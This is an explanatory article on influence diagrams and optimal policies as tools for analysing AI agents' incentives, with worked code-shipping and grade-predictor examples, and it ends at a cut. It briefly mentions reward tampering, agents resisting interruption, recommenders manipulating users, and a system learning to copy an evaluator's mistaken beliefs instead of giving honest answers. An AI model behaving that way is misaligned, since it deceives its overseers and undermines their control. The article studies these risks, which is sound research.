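# Influence diagrams and optimal policies in AI safety analysis

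## What an influence diagram is and how AI safety came to use it

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows show what the decision-maker knows when choosing, what the choice affects, and what the decision-maker wants. Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute devised the notation in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used it to study AI systems. They diagram the situation a system faces, assume that the system does whatever best serves its objective, and work out from the diagram which information it would use and which parts of its surroundings it would have reason to influence. The results are mostly theorems about optimal policies, which are decision rules that do at least as well on average as any other. How well these theorems apply to a real AI system depends on how well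 the diagram and the assumption of optimality fit that system.

### A small decision problem

Suppose an AI system has to decide whether to ship a piece of code or hold it back. The code is either correct or faulty, and the system can't check this directly. Before deciding, it sees only whether the code passed an automated test. The test is imperfect, so faulty code can pass. Shipping correct code is useful, and shipping faulty code does harm.

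The influence diagram for this problem has four arrows connecting four nodes: Y for whether the code is correct, T for the test result, D for the decision, and U for how good the outcome is.

- Y → T: the chance of a pass depends on whether the code is correct.
- T → D: the system knows the test result when it decides.
- Y → U: the value of the outcome depends on whether the code is correct.
- D → U: it also depends on whether the system shipped.

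Y and T are chance nodes, whose values the environment sets. By convention they are drawn as circles or ovals. D is a decision node, drawn as a rectangle. U is a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond. It has no outgoing arrows, and its value is a real number that the agent wants to be high. A node with an arrow into another node is that node's parent, so the parents of U are Y and D. A node's descendants are the nodes one can reach from it by following arrows. Y's descendants are T, D and U, and D's only descendant is U.

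The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it points to. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (2011), call an arrow into a chance node conditional, an arrow into a utility node functional and an arrow into a decision node informational. The first two kinds show what a variable depends on. An informational arrow, or information link, shows only what the agent knows. T → D means that the system knows the test result when it decides whether to ship, not that a pass causes it to ship or even makes shipping more likely. The diagram would still be correct if the system shipped everything, or shipped only what failed. Many authors draw information links as dotted lines to mark the difference.

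A missing arrow commits the modeller to more than a drawn one, because it rules out any direct dependence of one variable on another, whereas a drawn arrow merely allows it, however weak. There is no arrow from Y to D because the system cannot observe correctness directly, none from T to U because nobody cares about the test result for its own sake, and none from D to Y because shipping faulty code does not repair it.

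### Probabilities and expected value

So far the diagram has no numbers. To calculate anything, the modeller gives each chance node a table of conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of its values given the values of its parents. For T the table contains P(pass | correct), the chance that correct code passes, and P(pass | faulty), the chance that faulty code does. Y has no parents, so its table is just the overall proportion of correct code. U gets a number for each combination of correctness and decision.

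D gets no table. The agent supplies that part, in the form of a policy, a rule for what to do after a pass and what to do after a fail. Once there is a policy, the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor per node:

P(y, t, d) = P(y) · P(t | y) · P(d | t)

The lowercase letters stand for particular values, such as "correct", "pass" and "ship". The first two factors belong to the environment and the last to the agent. This division lets a modeller delete the arrow T → D, without changing any of the numbers, to find out what would change if the system could not see the test result.

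Since the outcome is uncertain, the agent cannot just pick the decision with the highest utility. The standard assumption is that it maximises expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bielza and colleagues give the example of an electric company choosing between two reactor designs. The conventional reactor has a 98% chance of earning $8 billion and a 2% chance of losing $4 billion, which gives an expected profit of 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 4 = $7.76 billion. The advanced reactor has a 66% chance of earning $12 billion, a 24.4% chance of a limited accident costing $6 billion, and a 9.6% chance of a major accident costing $10 billion, which gives an expected profit of about $5.5 billion. A company that cares only about money and has to choose without further tests should build the conventional reactor, although the advanced one has the higher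 possible profit.

In the code example the same calculation runs over eight combinations, two values each for Y, T and D:

E[U] = Σ P(y) · P(t | y) · P(d | t) · U(y, d)

The units of U need not be dollars. Any scale will do, so long as it measures what the agent is trying to maximise.

These formulas also explain why an influence diagram may contain no cycles, that is, no route along the arrows that leads back to its starting point. Without cycles, one can settle the variables in order, each after its parents: Y, then T, then D, then U. An arrow from U to D would make such an order impossible, because the system would have to know how well shipping turned out before it decided whether to ship. Real processes do have feedback, as when a team ships code, hears from users and ships again. A diagram can represent this by giving each round its own nodes, so that the outcome of the first decision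 feeds into the second decision rather than back into the first.

The safety literature often distinguishes the graph, which is just the nodes and arrows, from the model, which is the graph plus the numbers. Infinitely many models share the code example's graph, including one where the test is nearly perfect and one where it is no better than a coin toss. A conclusion drawn from the graph alone has to hold for all of them.

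### From decision trees to diagrams

Before influence diagrams, analysts drew decision trees. A tree has a branch for every value of every variable, in the order the decision-maker meets them. The tree for the code example splits on the test result, then the decision, then whether the code was correct, and ends in eight leaves. With ten yes-or-no variables, a tree can have 1,024 leaves, while the influence diagram has ten nodes.

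In 1973 the decision analysis group at the Stanford Research Institute was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to measure what the agency's information was worth. There were too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree, as the group's members later recalled in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, so the group turned to something new. According to Bielza and colleagues, Allen Miller invented the graphical convention, Ronald Howard coined the name, and the first paper to come out of the work was classified.

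Miller's *Software Development for Decision Analysis* (1974), an unclassified progress report from the following year, describes the problem the group was trying to solve. Without "coalescence", the merging of parts of a tree that repeat one another, even a simple process in which each state depends only on the one before would need an infinitely large tree. Merging branches safely requires knowing which variables depend on which, and the group had found that even three variables can be statistically related in 18 different ways. The report cites an internal memo of October 1974 called "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams". Miller, Howard, James Matheson and two colleagues described the group's work in a longer report in 1976, under the same defence research contract.

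Most later authors cite a paper from the early 1980s, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, reprinted 2005). *Influence Diagrams* presented the diagram as a description that a computer can process and that people without technical training can also read. Another practical advantage over the tree is that the diagram accepts probabilities in the form people are more likely to know. In a tree for the code example, the branch for correctness comes after the test result, so the analyst needs the probability that code is correct given that it passed. A tester is more likely to know the reverse, how often correct code passes.

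At first analysts still converted the finished diagram into a tree to solve it. Ross Shachter removed the need for that step in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), with an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from the diagram. The diagram's compact form works best when every variable is relevant in every scenario. In a fuller version of the reactor problem, where the company can pay for a test and some options disappear after a bad result, Bielza and colleagues count 21 scenarios in the tree. The ordinary influence diagram for the same problem needs dummy values to cover the cases that cannot arise, and expands to 144 scenarios.

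In all of this work, an analyst drew the diagram to find out what a client should decide. One of the larger examples, a system called IctNeo, models the treatment of jaundice in newborns for a public hospital in Madrid.

### From advising people to predicting AI systems

AI researchers were concerned about agents' incentives before they began using influence diagrams to analyze them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) traces the worry about what intelligent agents have an incentive to do back at least to Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Later work addressed particular versions of the problem, such as agents that resist interruption, but researchers lacked a common way to write these problems down.

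Everitt, Ortega and colleagues proposed one in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2019 paper from the AI company DeepMind. They ask which variables an agent would benefit from observing and which it would benefit from controlling. Decision analysts had long asked both questions on behalf of clients, for instance to find out what a market survey was worth. The DeepMind paper treats the answers as facts about the agent's incentives. Its running example is a machine learning system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The system sees the person's step count but not their physical activity, and its objective is the person's fitness. The graph is the same as in the code example except for its labels, so any conclusion that depends only on the graph holds for both.

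Two years later, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) made this change of purpose explicit in *Agent Incentives*. Influence diagrams had traditionally helped decision-makers choose better, they wrote, but "we invert the perspective" to predict what a machine learning system will do when trained on an objective. Their examples are a model that predicts students' grades for a university and an algorithm that picks posts for a user to click on. The designers of these systems want to know whether the grade predictor will treat applicants differently by race, or whether the recommender will try to change its users' opinions.

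In the shipping problem, a decision analyst would fill in the probabilities and tell a manager when to ship. A safety researcher assumes that training has already pushed the system towards high U and asks how it will behave, including whether it will pay attention to the test and whether it would gain by tampering with the test if it could. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the researcher's prediction is right only if the system has actually ended up with something close to the best policy. The analyst doesn't need a similar assumption about the manager, because advice about the best policy is sound even if the manager ignores it.

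The notation is attractive for safety work because designers often know the structure of a training setup long before they know any numbers, since they chose the objective and decided what information the system receives. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with university admissions. An outsider who notices that a university considers an applicant's choice of department cannot easily tell whether it wants to fill places evenly or is covertly using the choice as a stand-in for gender. People who train a machine learning system at least know the objective they trained it on.

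Some proposals for building safe AI describe only a system's structure. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams about a dozen training setups, including several such proposals, without specifying a training algorithm or task for any of them. Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are both ways for a system to learn human preferences, but their diagrams show a structural difference without using any probabilities. In reward modelling, the system uses people's feedback to learn a model of what they want, and that model produces the reward. In its diagram, preferences reach the reward only through the feedback data, and the system's own actions help determine what that feedback is about. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an AI system act side by side for the same reward, which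 only the human knows, and an arrow runs directly from the human's preferences to the reward.

Because the graph leaves out the numbers, it supports conclusions in one direction only. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a diagram can show that an agent has no instrumental goal of a given kind, but cannot show that it has one. Instrumental goals are things an agent pursues because they help it get something else. Since no arrow leads from D to the correctness of the code, the system cannot raise its utility by changing the code through its decision, whatever the probabilities are. If there were such an arrow, whether it could do so would depend on the numbers.

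Researchers have since drawn influence diagrams for many problems. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) list reward tampering (where a system alters its own reward function), hidden discrimination in classifiers, recommenders that polarise their users, and attempts to define honesty, deception and manipulation. Most of these applications require the arrows to represent causal relationships, but not every arrow in the original diagrams had to.

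*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) uses influence diagrams to represent the structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and warns that the structure of the real environment may be different. For example, a system might be trained to predict labels that its answers could not affect. After deployment, its answers may start to have effects because people act on them. According to Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, the system will still behave as if they had none, so the diagram to use for predicting its behaviour is the one from training.

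The utility node also needs careful reading. Many systems receive no reward after training, because their parameters no longer change. In the paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues call the utility in such cases "a kind of fiction", though the system still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" for treating something as an agent with goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. On this view, U need not correspond to anything inside the machine.

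The same authors say the stance is a poor guide when a system has limited reasoning ability or when an attacker has designed its inputs to fool it, because a model of a rational agent does not represent either well. The diagram of a code-shipping system that misreads a test log has the same four nodes and four arrows as that of one that reads it correctly, unless somebody adds a node for the misreading.

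## Policies, expected utility and optimal policies

A policy gives a probability for each option in every context, meaning every combination of values the agent might observe. An influence diagram doesn't specify the policy, so two systems that ship code can share a diagram even if one reads its test log correctly and the other misreads it.

In symbols, a policy is a conditional probability distribution π(d | c), where d is an option and c a context. The probabilities in each context are at least zero and add up to 1. The code example has two contexts, pass and fail, and two options, ship and hold, so two numbers describe any policy completely:

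p = π(ship | pass) and q = π(ship | fail)

With p = 1 and q = 0, the system ships exactly the code that passed. With p = q = ½, it ships code with probability ½ whatever the test result. A system that follows the first policy but misreads one log in twenty has p = 0.95 and q = 0.05. A policy is deterministic if all its probabilities are 0 or 1, and stochastic otherwise.

A policy can depend only on the decision's parents. No policy in this diagram can carry out the instruction "Ship if the code is correct", because no arrow runs from Y to D.

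An agent with several decisions needs one such rule for each, and authors use different terms for the single rule and the whole collection. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, call the rule at a single decision a "policy" and the collection a "strategy". Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, call the single rule a "decision rule" and the collection a "policy". AI safety papers mostly follow the second usage.

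### From a policy to a score

Suppose that 70% of the code is correct, and that the test passes 90% of correct code and 20% of faulty code. Shipping correct code is worth 10, shipping faulty code is worth −20, and holding is worth 0 either way.

The environment's tables already determine how often each combination of correctness and test result occurs:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
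| Faulty | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

These four numbers are the same under every policy, because neither Y nor T is a descendant of D. The probability that the system ships faulty code depends on the policy, so it is undefined until one is specified. It is 0.06 if the system ships only the code that passes and 0.30 if it ships everything.

Multiplying each cell of the table by the policy's factor, π(d | t), gives the joint distribution over all eight combinations. This distribution has the same form as in an ordinary probability model with no agent, and solvers use this. For example, *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011) scores a policy by replacing each decision node with a chance node whose probability table is the policy.

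In the sum for expected utility, the four combinations with "hold" contribute nothing, which leaves:

E[U] = 0.63p · 10 − 0.06p · 20 + 0.07q · 10 − 0.24q · 20 = 5.1p − 4.1q

The deterministic policies are the four ways of setting p and q to 0 or 1:

| Policy | p | q | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship if pass | 1 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Always ship | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never ship | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship if fail | 0 | 1 | −4.1 |

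An optimal policy is one whose expected utility is at least as high as that of every other policy the diagram allows:

π* ∈ argmax E_π[U]

The subscript shows that the expectation depends on the policy. "Argmax" means the set of policies that reach the maximum. Here the maximum is 5.1, and the only policy that reaches it is "ship if pass". No stochastic policy does as well, since lowering p or raising q lowers 5.1p − 4.1q.

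Applying Bayes' rule to what the system observes gives the same answer. Shipping has positive expected utility only if the code is more than two-thirds likely to be correct, because a mistake loses twice as much utility as a success gains. The probability that the code is correct is 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%, after a pass and 0.07 / 0.31, or about 23%, after a fail.

The optimal policy is only the best one available in this diagram for the given utilities, which may not be the right ones. It still ships faulty code 6% of the time and holds back correct code 7% of the time. A system that could see correctness directly would score 7, but the diagram does not allow that policy.

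### Randomness as a private input

There is another way to write a stochastic policy. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues treat a policy as a deterministic function of the observations and one extra variable, a private source of randomness:

d = f(c, ε)

Here ε works like a die roll whose result is available only to this decision. To ship 80% of the code that passes, the system rolls a ten-sided die after each pass and ships on any number from 1 to 8.

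Either form can be converted into the other. Given the function f, π(d | c) is the probability that f(c, ε) equals d. Given the probabilities, one can draw ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and ship whenever it is below π(ship | c). With more than two options, one divides the interval into one piece per option, each with length equal to that option's probability. The randomness must be independent of everything else in the model, because a die that tended to land low when the code was correct would act as a second test of the code.

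The conversion cannot reproduce every stochastic policy exactly if the private variable has only finitely many values, as *Agent Incentives* assumes. For example, a ten-sided die cannot produce a probability of exactly one third. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that a continuous variable would cover every stochastic policy but would add mathematical complications that his analysis does not need.

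The function also contains information that the probabilities leave out. Suppose two systems each ship half of everything. One ships when its die lands low, whatever the test result. The other ships on a low roll after a pass and on a high roll after a fail. Both have p = q = ½ and an expected utility of 0.5. But if the result changes from pass to fail while the roll stays the same, the first system makes the same decision and the second always reverses its decision. Only the function specifies what the agent would have done had it seen something else, which some definitions of incentives depend on.

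An agent can also randomise once, at the start, over complete deterministic policies. Game theorists call this a mixed policy, whereas a behavioural policy randomises separately at each decision. With one decision, the difference hardly matters. For example, an 80% chance of following "ship if pass" and a 20% chance of following "never ship" gives p = 0.8 and q = 0. With several decisions, randomising once can coordinate choices in ways that randomising separately cannot. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) shows that this advantage disappears under perfect recall, the assumption that at each decision the agent knows all its earlier decisions and what it observed at them. Every mixed policy then has a behavioural policy with the same expected utility.

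### Why one decision never requires randomness

In the code example, the best policy is deterministic. More generally, every influence diagram with one decision and finitely many options and contexts has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. The proof splits the problem into a separate choice for each context.

Start with the sum for expected utility and group its terms by context and option:

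E_π[U] = Σ_c Σ_d π(d | c) · W(c, d)

W(c, d) contains every factor in the expected utility except the policy. For a given context c and option d, it is the product of the environment's probabilities and the total utility, summed over the values of all the remaining variables. In the code example, W(pass, ship) = 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 5.1, W(fail, ship) = −4.1, and both values for holding are 0. These numbers come entirely from the environment's tables and the utilities, so changing the policy does not change them.

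In a single context c, the probabilities π(d | c) add up to 1, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the values W(c, d). This average cannot exceed the largest of those values, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on the best option.

What the agent does in one context also places no restriction on what it can do in another. It can therefore reach the largest value in every context at once, and the highest attainable expected utility is

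max E_π[U] = Σ_c max_d W(c, d)

Picking one best option in each context gives a deterministic policy with this score, which completes the proof. In the example, the sum is max(5.1, 0) + max(−4.1, 0) = 5.1.

A policy is optimal exactly when every option it might choose in a context is a best option there, because giving any probability to a worse option lowers the expected utility. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove this condition for one decision while the rules at all other decisions, if there are any, stay fixed.

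Choosing the best option separately in each context takes much less work than comparing whole policies. The number of deterministic policies is the number of options raised to the power of the number of contexts, because the agent picks an option independently in each context. Two options and two contexts give 2² = 4 policies. If the system saw ten pass-or-fail tests instead of one, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts and 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic policies, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could score that many policies one by one, but comparing shipping with holding in each of 1,024 contexts is easy.

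The proof relies on expected utility being a sum over contexts, which other objectives may not be. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), who develop faster ways of solving influence diagrams, also allow for agents that care about the average of their worst outcomes. For example, an agent might maximise its average utility over the worst 10% of cases. Under "ship if pass", the worst 10% consists of the 6% of cases that end at −20 and another 4% that end at 0, for an average of −12. Under "never ship" the average is 0, so this agent prefers "never ship". Which cases fall in the worst 10% depends on what the policy does in every context, so the agent can no longer optimise each context separately.

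When there are several decisions, W for one decision depends on the rules at the others. Suppose two systems each choose a file format without seeing the other's choice, and the result has value only if the formats match. The best format for each system then depends on the other's rule. In Nilsson and Lauritzen's main example, a vet tests a pig for a disease once a month and decides each time whether to treat it. If the breeder keeps no records, each of the three treatment decisions depends only on the latest test, and there are 4³ = 64 deterministic policies. With complete records, the context also includes earlier tests and treatments, and there are 2⁴² deterministic policies, about 4.4 trillion.

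Finding the best policy can then be hard even in diagrams that look simple. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* proves that deciding whether any policy beats a given score is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This holds even if every variable has at most three values and the graph has no loops, ignoring the direction of its arrows.

These harder problems still have a deterministic optimal policy, provided the agent can choose each decision's rule separately. Starting from any optimal policy, one can replace each rule in turn with a deterministic rule that does at least as well, holding the others fixed. Van Merwijk and colleagues point out that, as a result, a later decision gains nothing from directly observing an earlier one when no other information is involved, because the agent can fix the earlier choice in advance. The agent may need to randomise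 when it has to use the same rule in several places, or when someone predicts its policy and reacts to it.

### Ties

There can be more than one optimal policy. Suppose that shipping faulty code is worth −105 instead of −20. After a pass, W(pass, ship) is then 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 105 = 0, the same as for holding. Shipping after a fail is still worse than holding. Every policy with q = 0 is therefore optimal, whatever the value of p, including "ship if pass" and "never ship". These policies all achieve the highest attainable utility, 0, but a system that follows "ship if pass" ships 69% of all code, while one that follows "never ship" ships none.

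Ties like this one depend on a numerical coincidence, and a cost of 104 or 106 would break the tie. Other ties come from the structure of the problem. If the system could also choose the colour of the "shipped" message, and nobody's utility depended on the colour, every optimal policy would have one version for each colour.

A decision analyst can usually ignore ties, because the client needs only one good policy and any optimal one will do. Someone predicting what an AI system will do has to consider every optimal policy, because the system may have learned any of them. According to Terho and colleagues, several well-known algorithms return a single optimal policy and may never generate the others, whereas methods based on integer programming can find them all. In the tied example, an analyst whose software returned "never ship" might conclude that an optimal system ignores the test, even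 though "ship if pass" is also optimal and depends on the test result.

### Contexts that never occur

An optimal policy can also choose any option in a context that has probability zero. For example, if the test has a third possible result, "crash", that never occurs in the model, every entry W(crash, d) is a sum of terms multiplied by zero, so all options tie for best. There are now 2³ = 8 deterministic policies, and with the original utilities, two of them score 5.1. Both ship after a pass and hold after a fail, but one ships after a crash and the other holds.

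This gap matters more in practice than an exact tie, because a context that never came up in training may come up later. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an example that also involves judging code. Developers train a system to predict whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer, and every label in the training data is right. One policy is to predict whether the code is correct, and another is to predict what the engineer would say. Both are optimal in training, where their answers always agree, so expected utility on the training distribution gives no reason to prefer either. Their answers differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the training data did not include.

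Theorems have to allow for this. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system's best guess will be correct if its observations contain enough information, but only for contexts with positive probability.

With several decisions, whether a context occurs may depend on the agent. Suppose the system also decides whether to withdraw code after users complain. If it never ships anything, nobody complains, so its rule for handling complaints doesn't affect its score, and even a very bad rule would not make the policy any less optimal. According to *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), changing a decision rule can affect other variables only in a context that some strategy reaches with positive probability. The complaints context meets this condition, since a policy that ships code would reach it. Game theorists therefore often also require a strategy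 to make the best choice in situations it avoids.

### "All optimal policies" or "some optimal policy"

If a problem has several optimal policies, a sentence such as "the optimal policy responds to the test" may have no definite meaning. Definitions in AI safety therefore specify whether they apply to all optimal policies or only some.

Everitt and colleagues define incentives in terms of all optimal policies. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would change its decision under some intervention on that variable. Their definition of an instrumental control incentive, which concerns what an agent gains by influencing a variable, also covers every optimal policy. Carey does the same for side effects. Under his definition, an incentive to affect a variable exists if every optimal policy moves it more than some threshold away from where a chosen baseline policy would leave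 it.

Under an "all" definition, an incentive means that the agent cannot get the highest score without the behaviour. This excludes behaviour that is only incidental to some optimal policies. For example, if one optimal policy reacts oddly to a crash that never happens, there is still no incentive to react oddly, because another optimal policy does not react that way. In the tied example, the test has no response incentive, since "never ship" is optimal and does not depend on the test.

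The absence of an incentive is weak reassurance, because it means only that at least one optimal policy lacks the behaviour, and training may have produced a different one. Ruling a behaviour out requires showing that no optimal policy has it. This is much harder, because whenever there is a context of probability zero, some optimal policy takes the worst available action there.

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem of each kind. They consider an AI system whose answers are graded by an evaluator, and which might learn to give the answers the evaluator believes instead of its own best guesses. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then every system that is optimal across all conditions copies the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an honest system and one that copies the evaluator are both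 optimal in training. A training method that does not favor one over the other may produce either.

In the case with training mistakes, the developers have to change the evaluation, because no honest policy gets the highest score. In the other case, an honest system is already among those that are optimal under the objective, and the developers need some further way to select it.

Computer scientists who study games make the same distinction. Carey describes work on whether a property holds in some Nash equilibrium or in all of them. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. With one player, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy.

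### Regret

Few agents are exactly optimal. The usual measure of how far a policy falls short is its regret, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, write as δ:

δ = E_π*[U] − E_π[U]

Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal. If several policies are optimal, π* can stand for any of them, since they all have the same expected utility.

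In the code example, regret is 5.1(1 − p) + 4.1q. "Always ship" has a regret of 4.1, "never ship" 5.1 and "ship if fail" 9.2. The system that misreads one log in twenty has a regret of 0.05 × 5.1 + 0.05 × 4.1 = 0.46, so it gets about 91% of the attainable score. Regret does not measure how badly a particular case turned out, so a system that does harm by shipping faulty code after a pass still has zero regret if it was following the optimal policy.

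Regret also depends on the units of utility. Adding 100 to every outcome's utility leaves regret unchanged, but multiplying every utility by 100 makes regret 100 times larger without changing which policy is best. When Richens and Everitt compare agents across a thousand randomly generated problems with two options each, they divide the regret by the difference in expected utility between the options.

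A policy can have low regret and still do very badly in a rare context, because regret averages the policy's loss over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the test crashes once in 10,000 runs, and shipping after a crash yields 10,000 less utility than holding. A system that ships after every crash but is otherwise optimal has a regret of 1, less than a quarter of the regret of "always ship" in the original problem.

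A policy's regret also depends on the environment. If the share of correct code falls from 70% to 20%, passing code is no longer worth shipping, because W(pass, ship) becomes 0.18 × 10 − 0.16 × 20 = −1.4. "Never ship" is now optimal, and "ship if pass", which had no regret before, has a regret of 1.4. Richens and Everitt's theorems therefore consider agents that keep their regret below a fixed bound across a large set of changes to the environment, choosing a new policy for each. When a change makes crashes common, the agent's response to a crash determines a large part of its score.

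## Which observations an optimal policy needs

An optimal policy may ignore some of what the agent observes. *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013) points out that the graph's structure alone can show that the best policy based on only some of the observations does as well as the best policy based on all of them.

### What an observation is worth

The value of an observation is the difference between the highest expected utility attainable with the information link and the highest attainable without it. In the code example, the best policy with the test result is "ship if pass", which has an expected utility of 5.1. Without the arrow T → D, the system has to treat all code alike, and its best policy is to ship everything, which has an expected utility of 1. The value of the test is therefore 5.1 − 1 = 4.1.

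An observation is material if removing its link lowers the highest attainable expected utility. Value of information extends this idea to variables the agent does not yet observe, by adding a link and checking whether the new observation is material. Adding Y → D would let the system ship code exactly when it is correct and score 7, which is 1.9 more than with the test alone. The calculation needs no new probabilities, as *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes. The variable must not be a descendant of the decision, because the added link would then create a cycle.

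The comparison assumes that the agent adapts to whether it has the information, a condition that Everitt, Fox and colleagues state in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. Breaking an input to a finished system is a different experiment. If the test feed gets stuck on "fail", a system that keeps following "ship if pass" ships nothing and loses 5.1, more than the information was worth.

An observation's value also depends on what else the agent observes. The test is worth nothing to a system that can see directly whether the code is correct. Some observations are useful only in combination with others. Suppose that server outages make 10% of test runs fail, whether or not the code is correct. In the remaining runs, correct code always passes and faulty code passes two times in nine. The overall pass rates are then the same as before, 90% for correct code and 20% for faulty code.

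A report of outages does not raise the expected score by itself, because it contains no information about the code. It helps slightly when combined with the test result. If the test fails without an outage, the code must be faulty. If it fails during an outage, the result gives no information about the code, so the chance that the code is correct is still 70%, just above the two-thirds needed for shipping to raise the expected score. Shipping in that case adds 0.07 × 10 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.1, which raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.2.

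### Chains, forks and colliders

These calculations require numbers, whereas the graphical method uses d-separation, a rule for determining from a graph whether one variable can carry information about another, given what someone already knows. Applying the rule involves checking every path between the two variables, including paths that follow arrows backwards. Any path with more than one arrow consists of overlapping three-node segments, which come in three kinds.

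- **Chain:** Y → T → L, where L is a dashboard light that displays the test result, sometimes wrongly. The light carries information about correctness, but only by way of the test. For someone who knows the test result, the light adds nothing. Observing the middle node closes a chain.
- **Fork:** T₁ ← Y → T₂, where two separate tests check the same code. A pass on one makes a pass on the other more likely, because both depend on correctness. For someone who knows whether the code is correct, the first result says nothing about the second. Observing the middle node closes a fork.
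- **Collider:** Y → T ← S, where S is whether there was an outage. Correctness and outages are unrelated until someone sees the test result. After a fail, learning that the server was down raises the chance that the code is correct from 23% to 70%. Observing the middle node opens a collider, and so does observing one of its descendants, such as the light.

A set of observed nodes blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Otherwise the variables are d-connected.

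Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1988 that if two variables in a graph are d-separated by the observed set, they are independent given that set in every model with that graph. Later work showed that d-connected variables are dependent in at least one such model.

### The test for a useless observation

An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node that descends from the decision. In symbols:

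X ⊥ U_D | {D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {X}

Here ⊥ means d-separation, U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D, and Pa(D) \ {X} is the set of all observations except X. An observation that fails this condition is requisite.

Including D in the observed set holds the chosen option fixed, so a connection that runs only through the agent's own choice does not count. Including the other observations limits the test to what X adds to them. Considering only utility nodes downstream of D excludes payoffs that the agent cannot change. For example, if the team also earns a fee that depends only on the client, the client's name predicts the fee but does not help the team decide whether to ship.

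In the code example there are two paths from T to U. The chain T → D → U is closed, because D is in the observed set. The fork T ← Y → U is open, because the system does not see Y. The test is therefore requisite. If the system also sees the dashboard light L, the light is nonrequisite, because the observed test result closes the path L ← T ← Y → U. The outage report S is requisite, because the observed test result opens the collider at T in the path S → T ← Y → U.

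For larger graphs, Everitt and colleagues gave a procedure in 2019 that works with pencil and paper. The analyst marks the decision and all observations except X, follows the arrows forward from the decision to a utility node, and from there searches for X by moving backward along arrows. The search may switch from backward to forward at any unmarked node, but from forward to backward only at a marked node, and it may never go straight through a marked node. X is requisite if a route that follows these rules reaches it.

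Deleting the links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. In the code-shipping system, deleting the light's link reduces the number of contexts from four to two and the number of deterministic policies from 16 to four. Nilsson and Lauritzen report that each diagram has only one minimal reduction, with the same highest attainable utility as the original. They wanted to make diagrams faster to solve. In safety research, the reduced diagram shows which observations an optimal agent might need.

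The same shortcut would be unsafe for observations that are merely immaterial in a particular model. Suppose the system can't see the test result itself but sees two lights that both always show it correctly. Neither light is material, since the other is enough, but removing both lowers expected utility by 4.1. The graphical test classifies both lights as requisite because the same graph also fits models in which the lights are sometimes wrong.

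### The grade predictor

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a model that predicts the grades of a university's applicants. It sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. The diagram has these arrows:

- Race → High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy
- High school → Predicted grade
- Gender → Predicted grade
- Predicted grade → Accuracy

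Education stands for the quality of the applicant's schooling. The predicted grade is the decision. In this hypothetical group of students, race affects which school a student attends and gender has no effect on grades.

High school is requisite because the path from it through education and grade to accuracy contains no observed node. Gender is nonrequisite because both of its paths to accuracy are blocked. The first goes directly through the predicted grade, which the test holds fixed. The second is Gender → Predicted grade ← High school → Education → Grade → Accuracy. The predicted grade is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path at that node, but high school is observed and blocks it.

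The model does not observe race, but adding a link from race to the prediction tests whether it would gain from doing so. With that link, every path from race to accuracy passes through the observed high school or the fixed prediction, so race has no value of information. If the university hid the high school from the model, the path through high school would open and race could become useful. Race's lack of value of information does not settle whether the original predictor is fair, because that predictor relies on high school, which itself depends on race.

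The result for gender holds only because the diagram has no route from gender to grades that bypasses high school. If gender also affected grades through, for example, the choice of degree course, a path would open and gender would be requisite.

### Why the test is correct

A test of this kind is sound if it never rules out an observation that is useful in some model, and complete if it rules out every observation that is useless in all models.

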